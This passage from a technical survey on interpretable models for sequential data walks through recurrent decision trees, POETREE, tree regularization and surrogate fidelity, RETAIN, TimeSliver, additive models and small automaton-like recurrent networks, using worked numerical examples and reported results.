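| 3 to 6 | close to 0 | −0.99 | none | −0.99 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.99 | none | −0.99 | −1 |

At the first step the memory is 0, so the input, −0.25, goes to the leaf that writes. Multiplying it by 37.63 gives −9.41, whose tanh is almost exactly −1 (the paper prints −0.99). The memory is now below −0.23, so every later input takes the top "yes" branch, where neither leaf can write, and the trigger produces −1. If the first input is 0.3 instead, the memory goes to almost exactly +1. The near-zero inputs then end at the bottom leaf, which also leaves the memory unchanged, and the trigger produces +1.

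These two cases show what the cell does. It holds 0 until the first input arrives, and then a number near −1 or +1 for that input's sign. The two-cell network described earlier stores the sign in much the same way, but it is not obvious where to start reading its weights. In the tree, a reader can start at the leaf with the open gate.

The thresholds −0.23 and 0.13 apply to the memory, which is almost always close to −1, 0 or +1. Many other thresholds would therefore work nearly as well, and these exact values are probably an accident of training. They are easy to mistake for information about the task, such as that an input of −0.2 counts as neutral.

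### First inputs that are too small

The tree has a weakness that Marton and Schneider do not discuss but that follows from the numbers they report. If the first input is very close to zero, the first write leaves the memory between −0.23 and 0.13, so the next input, which is only noise, also reaches the writing leaf.

Suppose the first input is 0.002 and the second is −0.01. The first adds tanh(0.075), or 0.075, to the memory. The memory is still below 0.13, so the second input adds tanh(−0.376), which is −0.36. The memory is now −0.28, which is below −0.23, so the tree cannot write to it again. At the trigger, the tree outputs −1 although the first input was positive.

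To find all the first inputs at risk, one can solve for the values at which a single write just reaches each threshold:

```
tanh(37.63 · x) = −0.23   →   x = −0.0062
tanh(37.63 · x) =  0.13   →   x =  0.0035
```

The tree may therefore give the wrong sign when the first input lies between about −0.006 and 0.0035. First inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so about 1% of them fall in this range. The calculation agrees with the printed example, where an input of −0.25 is far outside the range and one write is enough.

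Some of these cases succeed because the noise pushes the memory in the right direction. If the memory is still between the thresholds when the trigger arrives, the output is +1 whatever the first input was. Even if every case in the range failed, accuracy over all outputs would be 0.9986, because each sequence has six easy zeros. Marton and Schneider do not report this accuracy for the small tree, but it would hardly reveal the problem. The larger trees in the main experiment must have had a smaller range of failures, or none, to reach an accuracy of 1.000.

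The weakness arises because a learned tree can only test thresholds, so it checks whether the memory lies in an interval around 0. In the idealised tree that Marton and Schneider drew to introduce the method, one test checks whether the memory is exactly 0, so any nonzero first input closes the memory permanently. The large weight of 37.63 limits the problem by pushing nearly every first input well outside the interval. With a weight of 1, more than a third of first inputs would be at risk.

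Because the model is readable, someone with the tree and a calculator can find the inputs on which it may fail without running it on any data. A test set of a few hundred sequences might contain only one or two of these inputs. But the analysis was easy because the model had only one cell, one input and one leaf that writes. With five cells and several writing leaves, the tree's tests can depend on combinations of stored values, and the analysis would take much longer.

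### Writes with many inputs and cells without names

Marton and Schneider present their work as a proof of concept. They used no real data, and they did not compare the model with boosted trees (large sets of ordinary trees) that receive recent values as extra columns, called lagged features. That comparison is probably the most important one missing, because people who use trees on time series usually use this method. Marton and Schneider also note that boosted trees often beat neural networks when data are limited.

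Any window model fails if the delay is long enough, but the delays in the experiment never exceeded seven steps. An ordinary tree with a window of seven values could solve the first task with two tests, one on the current input and one on the input six steps earlier. It would have no memory to interpret and no trouble with small first inputs. A recurrent tree should have an advantage when delays last hundreds of steps or vary widely. A closed gate can hold a value for that long, but the tree first has to learn when to close it, and Marton and Schneider didn't test whether training still succeeds with such delays.

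The writes may also be much harder to read in practice than in these examples. ReMeDe trees have axis-aligned tests, but the amount a leaf adds to a memory cell is the tanh of a weighted sum of all the inputs. The small tree has only one input, so the sum has a single weight. A hospital model with 30 measurements and five memory cells would have 150 weights at each leaf that writes. A reader could see exactly when the memory changes, but what goes into it would be as hard to understand as in an ordinary recurrent network. Restricting each write to one variable would solve this, but might make the model less accurate.

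Even when a write is simple, the memory cell has no stated meaning. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) reports a similar problem with a tool that turns controllers, which are rules for choosing actions, into decision trees. Some goals, such as visiting two places in turn, require a controller to remember what it has already done, so the tool adds this memory to the tree as one more variable. The memory states are only numbers, so a test such as "automaton state ≤ 2" has, in the paper's words, "hardly any interpretable meaning". The paper suggests building the memory from the written goal in a way that keeps track of what each state stands for. A ReMeDe tree learns its memory from examples and has no written goal, so a person has to work out the meaning of each cell from the leaves that change it. Some other researchers require memory to have a meaning people can understand from the start.

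No later work appears to have extended ReMeDe trees or tried them on real sequences. Marton and Schneider released the paper in February 2025 and presented a shorter version, with four more co-authors, at a workshop that year. They suggested combining many recurrent trees into an ensemble, which might improve accuracy but would make the model much harder to read. Marton's 2026 dissertation still lists recurrent decision trees as a direction for future research.

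*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a trained network, which may be recurrent, into a tree. This avoids the difficulty of training a tree with memory, but the tree's tests have to reproduce what the neurons compute, which is based on weighted sums.

*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) uses trees to control simulated agents. The trees output a short series of planned actions instead of a single one. In one version the agent carries out only the first action, and the rest are a forecast for the person watching, who can step in if the plan looks wrong. The best of these trees matched neural networks in three of four simulated environments, with up to 80% fewer parameters. They have no memory cells, so they would not solve the delayed-sign task, but a forecast could be useful alongside a memory. A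 nurse who cannot tell what a stored number means might still recognise that the next few planned actions are wrong.

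## Trees with probabilistic splits and networks trained to resemble trees

A ReMeDe tree shows the tests that the model runs. Two other methods also produce readable trees for sequences, but the tests they show are not exactly the ones the model runs. One trains a tree with probabilistic splits and simplifies it for display. The other trains a recurrent network and fits a tree to its predictions.

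Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) took the first approach in *POETREE*. They wanted to describe how doctors make decisions, using only records of past care. At each visit, their model uses the patient's new measurements and a history vector (its hidden state) to predict what the doctor will do.

### Soft splits

Each test in POETREE is a gate that gives a probability of taking the "yes" branch:

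```
p = σ(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b)
```

The inputs x_1 to x_n include every measurement and every number in the history vector. The weights and the constant b come from training, and σ is the sigmoid. Every patient reaches every leaf with some probability, which is the product of the probabilities along the path. A tree with three gates might give these values for one patient:

```
gate a
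├─ yes (0.60): gate b
│              ├─ yes (0.55): leaf 1, probability 0.33
│              └─ no  (0.45): leaf 2, probability 0.27
└─ no  (0.40): gate c
               ├─ yes (0.90): leaf 3, probability 0.36
               └─ no  (0.10): leaf 4, probability 0.04
```

The model uses the decision from the most probable leaf, here leaf 3, but a person who followed the more likely branch at each gate would end at leaf 1.

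Soft splits make training easier because the gates need no rounding. Every patient also contributes to every gate, which Pace and colleagues think may reduce overfitting on datasets of a few thousand patients.

Each leaf holds probabilities for the doctor's possible actions, a history vector to pass to the next visit, and a forecast of the patient's next measurements. The forecast shows what the doctor might have expected to happen. Its average relative error was 13% on one medical dataset and 26% on another.

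The tree starts small and grows during training. The algorithm replaces a leaf with a gate and two new leaves, trains the new part, and keeps it only if predictions improve on held-out patients. When no further split helps, it retrains the whole tree and removes branches that patients rarely reach. The resulting trees had about 40% fewer parameters than full trees of the same depth. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) found a similar advantage when copying a heating controller into soft trees. With enough gates, trees grown step by step came closer to the controller's performance than full trees with the same number of gates did.

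### POETREE against a recurrent network

Pace and colleagues used two sets of real records. In the first, from a study of Alzheimer's disease with 1,625 people, their model predicted at each visit whether the doctor would order a brain scan. In the second, it predicted antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients. They mainly compared it with an LSTM of 64 cells. Another model, INTERPOLE, represents the doctor's beliefs about the patient's condition as a point on a diagram that has a region for each action.

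| Model | Scans, AUROC | Scans, Brier | Antibiotics, AUROC | Antibiotics, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETREE | 0.62 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Recurrent network | 0.59 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Tree without memory | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The ranges are standard errors over five runs, and those for antibiotics were all below 0.04.

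POETREE's lead over the network in AUROC was smaller than one standard error on the scans and only 0.01 on antibiotics, where the network gave better probabilities. So the two were about equally accurate, which is a good result for a small tree. Memory clearly helped, since the tree without it was close to chance on both tasks. But the sequences were short, with a median of three visits in the Alzheimer's data and at most six steps in intensive care, so the experiment provides little evidence about long delays.

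An AUROC of 0.62 is also low in absolute terms, which limits one proposed use of the model, finding unusual decisions. Pace and colleagues found that in 8.4% of visits, the model predicted a scan with 90% confidence but the doctor did not order one. Some of these may be lapses in care, but a model this weak will also flag many sound decisions.

### What the displayed tree leaves out

A gate that uses a weighted sum of every measurement is hard to read, so Pace and colleagues simplify the tree before showing it. They first add the history vector's contribution to the constant b, because the history is already known when the patient arrives. This gives a separate tree for each visit, with gates that depend only on the new measurements. They then keep only the largest weight in each gate.

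Suppose a gate in the antibiotics model computes this sum, with each measurement in standard deviations above its average:

```
0.8 · temperature + 0.6 · white cells + 0.5 · heart rate − 0.8
```

The displayed test is "temperature > 1", since 0.8 · 1 − 0.8 = 0. For a patient with values of 0.5, 1.5 and 1, the full sum is 1.0, so the gate gives "yes" a probability of 0.73. The displayed test gives "no" because the temperature is only 0.5. The results differ because the displayed tree leaves out the patient's white cells and heart rate.

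This simplification costs accuracy:

| Version of the tree | Scans, accuracy | Antibiotics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| Largest weight only | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Largest weight, with forecasts in place of the other measurements | 75.4% | 76.0% |

Converting POETREE's soft tree lowered its AUROC on the scans from 0.62 to 0.59, the same as the recurrent network's. Its small lead therefore exists only in the version with weighted sums, which people do not see. Hirota and colleagues say that soft trees generally lose quality in this conversion.

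Pace and colleagues also tried to close the gap during training with a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero. The full and simplified trees then performed equally well on the scans, with an accuracy of 75%. But their AUROC was only 0.52, no better than that of a tree without memory, so the simplified tree was faithful to a model that could barely tell the cases apart. A milder penalty worked better on artificial data, where it lowered the full tree's accuracy by 0.7% and raised the simplified tree's by 5%.

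The simplified trees can also contain impossible paths. One tree split patients by whether their last scan had shown a low volume in the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and then split the "yes" branch by whether the volume was not low. Pace and colleagues remove such impossible branches, along with any that patients have less than a 5% chance of reaching, and report that this causes almost no loss of accuracy.

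### As many memory states as leaves

According to the paper's appendix, the next history vector comes from the single most probable leaf, and in the standard version each leaf always produces the same vector. After any visit, the memory can therefore hold only as many different values as the tree has leaves, even though the history vector for the scan data has eight numbers. The researchers limited trees to five levels, which allows at most 32 leaves, and the trees for the scan data averaged 3.3 levels. The small number of possible values also helps explain why they could shrink the history vector to a single number and lose less than 5% in accuracy.

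The limit makes the memory easier to read. A tree with eight leaves can be displayed as nine trees, one for the first visit and one for each leaf the patient might have reached last time. A reader can ignore the eight numbers and treat the memory as a record of the last leaf. But the model cannot store a quantity such as an exact temperature, which a ReMeDe tree can at least approximate because what it writes to memory depends on the input.

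A few states are enough for some useful rules. In the artificial dataset, the doctor treats a patient who has tested positive at any of the last three steps. Four leaves can express this rule, if the memory records how long ago the last positive test will have been at the next step:

```
positive now?
├─ yes: treat, store "one step ago"
└─ no:  memory is "one step ago"?
        ├─ yes: treat, store "two steps ago"
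        └─ no:  memory is "two steps ago"?
                ├─ yes: treat, store "none"
                └─ no:  do not treat, store "none"
```

Pace and colleagues nevertheless found it hard to train the standard version on this task. One possible reason is that the model uses only the most probable leaf, so a later error gives a gradient for changing what that leaf writes but not for choosing a different leaf. They switched to leaves that multiply the old history vector by a table of weights before storing it. That model reached an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.98 for the recurrent network, and the number of leaves does not limit its memory. However, it is harder to read, and on the scan data the same change raised the number of parameters from 130 to 522.

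This second version clearly feeds a continuous hidden state back into a decision tree, three years before Marton and Schneider did.

### Five clinicians' scores

Five practising UK clinicians rated out of ten how well they could understand each model's decisions, without knowing which model the researchers had developed. The tree without memory scored 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and the recurrent network 0.3. The clinicians said the trees resembled how they work through a case, but they found the history vector hard to interpret.

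According to the appendix, Pace and colleagues illustrated the network in the survey with tables of its hidden state, eight unlabelled numbers per visit, although they had also calculated feature importances for it. It would be surprising if any clinician could read those tables, so the network's score does not show how well post-hoc explanation works. A fair test would have shown the clinicians the best available explanation of the network.

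The clinicians' score of 8.3 was for the simplified POETREE tree, which had an AUROC of 0.59. They also gave their highest score to a model that predicted little better than chance. Their ratings show which format they preferred. Unlike the participants in the apartment-price experiment, they did not have to predict what a model would do.

### Training a network that a tree can copy

In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik built decision trees to mimic an already trained neural network. If the network computes a complicated function, such a surrogate tree must either grow large or copy it badly.

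Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, tried to make the network easier to copy. Many different networks can reach similar accuracy on the same data, so they looked for one that a small tree could imitate. Their method, tree regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss:

```
total loss = prediction loss + λ · average path length
```

To calculate the average path length, they run the network on the training data, turn its outputs into yes-or-no predictions, and fit an ordinary decision tree to those predictions. They then average the number of tests each example passes through. The number λ sets how much simplicity matters. They chose path length over the total number of tests in the tree because a few odd cases may need long branches.

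Fitting a tree involves all-or-nothing choices, so the path length has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore use a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from all the main network's weights. They train it on up to 100 pairs of weights and measured path lengths, collected as the main network learns, and add examples from random sets of weights. Because the small network is differentiable, its estimate can guide gradient descent. On the speech data, an epoch that included training the small network took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 for an ordinary penalty. Retraining it only every 25 epochs reduced the average to 2,191 seconds per epoch.

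The main networks were GRUs, but the surrogate trees appear to have no memory. Wu and colleagues fitted them to the input data and the network's outputs, apparently treating each time step as a separate example. For speech, they required at least 5,000 examples in every leaf but had only 3,697 training recordings, so the examples must have been time steps. Such a tree makes the same prediction for two patients with the same current readings but different histories, which would limit how well it could copy a network that relies heavily on its hidden state.

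### Sepsis, HIV and speech

The largest experiments used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, clinic records of 53,236 people with HIV, and recordings of 630 English speakers. The sepsis network predicted five outcomes at once, including death in hospital and ventilator use. The speech network had to recognise consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

At short path lengths, tree regularization usually gave higher AUROC than both the standard penalties on large weights and decision trees trained directly on the outcomes. The gains were 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis for paths of 2 to 10 tests, and similar on speech for paths of 20 to 30 tests. For one HIV outcome, a low count of immune cells, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

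The detailed sepsis results show how much accuracy this simplicity costs. Path length here is the total over all five outcomes:

| Model | Death in hospital, AUROC | Ventilation, AUROC | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 100 cells, no tree penalty | 0.73 | 0.88 | 94 |
| GRU, λ = 70 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 61 |
| GRU, λ = 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 48 |
| GRU, λ = 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 26 |
| GRU, λ = 8,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 13 |
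| Decision tree trained on the outcomes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.82 | 32 |

A moderate penalty cut the path length by a third without reducing accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly as the penalty increased further. Logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, was far more accurate than the GRU with λ = 5,000, and a tree imitating it had only slightly longer paths than the GRU's tree. An unpenalised GRU with 30 cells scored higher than all of these, with 0.76 and 0.89, at a path length of 73.

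Wu and colleagues showed the trees for λ = 2,000 to a specialist in sepsis. The ventilation tree made sense to him because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, since it gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure. This led to useful hypotheses about variables missing from the data, but the tree might also have made these odd predictions because it failed to copy the network.

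### What a fidelity of 0.81 means

The fidelity scores show how often each tree agreed with its network on test data:

| Prediction | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Sepsis: death in hospital | 0.81 |
| Sepsis: death within 90 days | 0.88 |
| Sepsis: ventilation | 0.90 |
| Sepsis: median and maximum dose of blood-pressure drugs | 0.92 and 0.93 |
| HIV: low immune-cell count | 0.84 |
| HIV: therapy success | 0.88 |
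| HIV: poor adherence to treatment | 0.90 |
| HIV: death; onset of AIDS | 0.93 for both |
| Speech: stop consonants | 0.85 |

With a fidelity of 0.81 and one prediction per patient, the tree's prediction differs from the network's for 190 of every 1,000 patients. In practice the network makes a new prediction every hour, and the sepsis records average 15 hours. If disagreements were independent from hour to hour, about 95% of patients would have at least one. They probably cluster in the same patients, so the true share should be lower, but it could still be well above 19%.

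Each outcome is yes or no, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the network is right for 110 of the 190 patients on whom they disagree, and the tree for 80. The network is then right for 30 more patients in 1,000, and that entire advantage comes from cases in which the tree's output does not match the network's prediction. This strengthens Rudin's objection to explanations with 90% agreement, because the tree fails as an explanation in exactly the cases that justify using the network.

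Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) accept part of this in a longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. They call a fidelity of 1 undesirable "in some sense" because they want the network to handle cases that a small tree would get wrong. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but clinicians then need to know which cases those are.

One way to tell them is to report fidelity separately for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does for surrogate trees. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients reach leaves with a fidelity of 0.95, and the other 400 reach leaves with a fidelity of 0.60. The tree disagrees with the network on 30 patients in the first group and 160 in the second, again a total of 190. A doctor could use the tree's explanation for the first group and disregard it for the second.

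The fidelity scores for rare outcomes are also hard to judge without knowing how often the network predicted those outcomes. If a network predicted death for only 150 of 1,000 patients, a tree that always predicted survival would have a fidelity of 0.85 but explain nothing about how the network made its predictions.

The 2019 paper also proposes improving the trade-off by fitting a separate tree to each of several groups of patients, because the researchers doubt that a single tree small enough to follow can always reach a fidelity of, say, 0.95. Doctors suggested the groups, such as three levels of organ failure or five types of intensive-care unit. The penalty applies to the group with the longest paths, so training cannot make one group's tree trivial to compensate for another's complexity. At short path lengths, this gave more accurate networks than a single tree did. An intensive-care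 specialist who saw nine of the trees found that the groups matched how he already thought about patients. The experiments mostly used networks without memory, but the researchers expect the method to work for recurrent ones too.

### Recent surrogates, large and exact

Many recent surrogate trees copy controllers, which choose a series of actions. If the tree will also act in the controller's place, a small error can lead to a situation that the controller never encountered, for which the tree has no training examples. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore collects training data in rounds, including situations that the tree's own actions lead to. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) copies a neural controller into a large tree, then prunes it and measures performance after each cut, so the user can see how much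 each cut changes performance and decide where to stop.

A tree that copies a network closely can be very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copied the controllers of several cooperating agents into trees with about 1,800 tests each when limited to 15 levels, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. Reading 1,800 tests at ten seconds each would take five hours. Software can check a tree of this size for forbidden behaviour, but the result applies only to the tree. A network that agrees with the tree on most inputs may still misbehave on the others.

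Surrogates for forecasting models face similar problems. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) uses boosted trees as the surrogate, which can follow complicated forecasts closely but are too numerous to read. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) used weighted sums of a few past values as simpler surrogates and measured what the simplification lost. Their method first ranks past values by how much the forecasting model's internal state changed around them. To test a ranking, they replaced the top values with averages and checked whether the forecast changed more than it did with other replacements.

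| Dataset | Passed, ranking alone | Passed, with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Exchange rates | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| Influenza-like illness | 67.1% | 50.6% |
| Weather | 96.3% | 72.1% |

The surrogate made the explanation less faithful on every dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the large drops in faithfulness to relationships that a weighted sum cannot represent, and they advise against using the surrogate where it fits badly.

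An exact copy would avoid all these disagreements. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a sample from agreement on every possible input. It cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to turn any set of boosted trees into one tree that gives the same answer as the original set on every input.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* presents a method for converting a neural network into a decision tree with one level for each neuron. If each neuron has two modes, off and on, the number of possible paths doubles at every level, so 20 neurons can produce about a million paths. The conversion is exact only for neurons whose response consists of straight-line pieces. GRUs and LSTMs use sigmoid and tanh curves, which the method would have to approximate with many short pieces, and each extra piece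 adds a branch.

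## Other small sequence models built to be read

People can also read part of the computation in some sequence models that are not trees. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a network for medical records whose prediction is a sum, with one term for each diagnosis, drug and procedure at each visit.

### RETAIN's sum of contributions

RETAIN first turns each medical code k into a list of learned numbers, e_k. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest and produce weights. One network gives each visit j a single weight α_j, and these weights add up to 1. The other gives each visit a list of weights β_j, as long as e_k. The contribution of code k at visit j is

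```
contribution = α_j · (w_1 β_j1 e_k1 + … + w_m β_jm e_km) · x_jk
```

Here x_jk is 1 if the code appears at that visit and 0 if it doesn't, and w_1 to w_m are the output weights. The model adds all the contributions and a constant b, then applies a sigmoid to turn the total into a probability.

Suppose each list has only one number (the real ones had 128), with w = 4 and b = −3.6. A patient has a skin disorder at the first visit, then heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the second:

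| Visit | Code | α | β | e | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Heart valve disease | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Irregular heartbeat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The contributions add up to 2.6, and subtracting 3.6 gives −1, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. The sum is exact because the model computes the risk this way.

A doctor cannot tell from it what the risk would be with a different record. Subtracting the 0.8 for the irregular heartbeat gives a total of −1.8, or a 14% risk. But without that code, the two recurrent networks would process a different history and could produce different weights. If α became 0.5 for both visits, the skin disorder would contribute 0.5 and the valve disease 1.0, giving a total of −2.1, or an 11% risk.

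Choi and colleagues give an example of such a change. RETAIN estimated one patient's risk of heart failure at 24.7%. When the researchers added two heart drugs to the record, the estimate fell to 21.7%, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit shrank. Readers can see that these contributions shrank but not why, because that depends on the recurrent networks, which are as opaque as any others.

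The main experiment used 18 months of records from 3,884 people who later developed heart failure and 28,903 similar people who did not.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.790 |
| Feed-forward network on code counts | 0.826 |
| Recurrent network | 0.871 |
| RETAIN | 0.871 |

RETAIN was as accurate as the recurrent network, and both did much better than the models that ignored the order of visits. RETAIN's predictions depend on that order. When the researchers reversed the example patient's visits, putting the heart problems before the skin problems, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. The evidence on readability is much weaker, since it consists of this one patient's record.

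### TimeSliver's segments and scores

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, build a classifier that adds up short, overlapping segments of a time series. It describes each segment in two ways. Z is easy to read. The model sorts each variable's values into bins and records how much of the segment falls into each bin, for example that heart rate was "high" for 60% of it. Q is a list of features from a learned convolution, and these have no stated meaning. The model multiplies each entry of Z by each entry of Q and adds up the products over all segments:

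```
P_ij = Z_1i Q_1j + Z_2i Q_2j + Z_3i Q_3j + …
```

The output for each class is a weighted sum of the entries of P, so it splits exactly into one part per segment. The sum loses the order of the segments, so for tasks where order matters, the researchers add position information to the series before the convolution.

TimeSliver also calculates a score for each time step, but these scores are not the exact parts. For each entry of P, the method divides a segment's product by the largest product of the same sign in any segment. Pandey and colleagues do this to stop large but irrelevant values from dominating. It can change which segment comes out on top, as in this example with two segments and two entries of P:

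| | Weight | Products, segments 1 and 2 | Exact parts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 0.1 | 10 and 5 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.05 |
| Entry B | 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.20 |
| Total | | | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.10 and 0.25 |

Segment 1 adds more to the output, but segment 2 gets the higher score. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* that such scores still do well in faithfulness tests on recommender systems.

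TimeSliver averaged 75.6% accuracy on 26 standard datasets, compared with 74.3% for the best of the other methods. It did best on electrical signals from the body, but on motion data it scored 90.9%, while the best network scored 96.4%.

### Additive models over time

In RETAIN, the contribution of one code depends on the rest of the record. Additive models remove this dependence. *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (2020) gives the general form:

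```
prediction = constant + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n)
```

Some versions also pass the total through a fixed function such as a sigmoid. Each f can be a small neural network. Because it has only one input, a person can plot it as a curve instead of reading its weights. *Neural Additive Models for Nowcasting* (2022) applies this to very short-term forecasts and gives a contribution for each variable at each time step. With 30 measurements and a 24-hour window, that makes 720 contributions for one hourly forecast. Each is simple, but a reader would need some way to group them.

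Additive models cannot represent some simple rules about sequences, such as sounding an alarm whenever a valve has changed position since the last reading. The model would have to give a high total for open-then-closed and closed-then-open, and a low total for open-open and closed-closed. But the two changes together use the same four terms as the two cases without a change, so both pairs have the same combined total. Therefore, no choice of curves can make both changes high and both of the other cases low.

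Su (2023) says in *FocusLearn* that additive models can predict far worse than deep networks on time series. Su put a recurrent network and an attention layer in front of the additive model's curves, which raised accuracy to about the level of deep networks. Su calls the result fully interpretable, but this is true only of the last stage, where a reader can see how each selected feature affects the prediction. The recurrent network that processes the history is still opaque.

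### Trees that write down their memory

The valve alarm is the smallest case of parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A decision tree can represent parity, but Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* that it needs at least 2^n leaves for a string of n digits, which is more than a million leaves for 20 digits. Every path through the tree must check every digit, because flipping a skipped digit would change the right answer but not the tree's answer.

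An autoregressive tree avoids this by working in steps. It reads the last L symbols, outputs one more, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs again. Given 1, 0, 1, 1, it can output "odd, odd, even, odd". Each new word depends only on the previous word and on one digit a fixed distance back, so the tree can be tiny. Gan and colleagues show that a small tree can run any finite automaton in this way, meaning any machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol.

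This memory is unusually easy to audit, because the model writes it out in words and a person can check each step. But the window has to be long enough to hold the whole input. The proof also shows only that a suitable tree exists, and Gan and colleagues leave open how to train one to write useful intermediate steps.

The trees they did train are much harder to read. To generate text, they replaced the window with a weighted average of the past words' vectors, so each test compares one number in this average with a threshold. A set of trees with about 0.3 million parameters did better on simple children's stories than a Transformer with about 1 million. The researchers can show which word is most relevant to a given test, but nobody could read the whole set. The good results therefore come from a quite different model than the readable design. Autoregressive trees were introduced in 2002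 for time series, where each test could use an actual past value.

### Recurrent networks with a few states

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, make a network's hidden state behave like the state of an automaton. Their network learns k reference vectors, s_1 to s_k. After each ordinary recurrent update, it compares the result u_t with every reference vector and turns the similarities into probabilities, which it uses to mix the vectors:

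```
α_i = exp(u_t · s_i / τ) / (sum of exp(u_t · s_j / τ) over all j)
h_t = α_1 s_1 + α_2 s_2 + … + α_k s_k
```

The number τ controls how much the network mixes its reference vectors. As τ approaches 0, the hidden state becomes a single reference vector. Wang and Niepert prove that a GRU of this kind then behaves exactly like a finite automaton, so a person can list its states and draw an arrow from each state for each input symbol.

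They trained GRUs on five standard tasks, each with a rule for accepting strings of 0s and 1s, such as accepting only strings with no 0. These were the tasks on which an ordinary GRU had reached perfect training accuracy within an hour. On all five, they recovered the smallest correct automaton, even though the network had 50 states available. They used τ = 1, which still allows mixing, but the network hardly mixed in the example they plot.

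The method works differently in an LSTM because an LSTM has a separate memory cell. Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs to recognise correctly matched brackets up to five levels deep, then tested them on 10 to 20 levels. The error rate was 33.4% for an ordinary LSTM and 0.1% for their version, which also had extra connections from the memory cell to the gates. Their version used mainly two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and kept the count of open brackets in the memory cell, so a diagram of the two states would omit the count that determines the answer.

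Their best LSTM misclassified the sentiment of 9.2% of film reviews, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary LSTM. To show what the states mean, they list the words most likely to lead to each of four states. One state follows words like "loved" and "definitely", and another follows words like "worst" and "terrible", so they call these positive and negative. The other two are harder to name. For example, the top words for one are "not", "or", "Italian" and "never".

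### Networks with one to four memory cells

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, keep the hidden state continuous but make it very small, and use these networks to study how animals and people learn from rewards. In the simplest task, a monkey chooses between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the odds switch without warning. The researchers fit a separate GRU to each animal. It receives the last choice and its outcome, and predicts the next choice.

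They used six tasks and eight datasets, including these:

| Task | Subjects | Trials | Memory cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options whose odds switch | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 2 |
| Options that lead by chance to one of two places | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 2 |
| The same, but the links to the places also switch | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 |
| Three tasks with more options or stages | 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people | 150 to 200 each | 5 to 20 |

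On the animal data, the researchers compared the networks with more than 30 hand-written models from psychology and neuroscience. The tiny networks predicted held-out choices better than all of these models on every dataset, and larger networks did no better than the tiny ones. Some of the gains were small. The networks also have more freedom to fit the data, because a network with one or two cells has 40 to 80 parameters, while a typical hand-written model has 2 to 10.

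This freedom requires a lot of data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from one animal to outperform the hand-written models, far more than most people complete in an experiment. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all the subjects and then trained a tiny one to copy its predictions for one subject. For one mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

The weights of a tiny GRU are no easier to read than those of the two-cell network for the delayed-sign task, so the researchers plot its behaviour. With one cell and two options, the cell's value determines the current preference. They plot the change in preference against the previous preference, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward. These four curves describe the whole model. For one monkey, the curves showed that an unrewarded choice moved its preference towards indifference, and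 that how fast it learned depended on how strong its preference already was.

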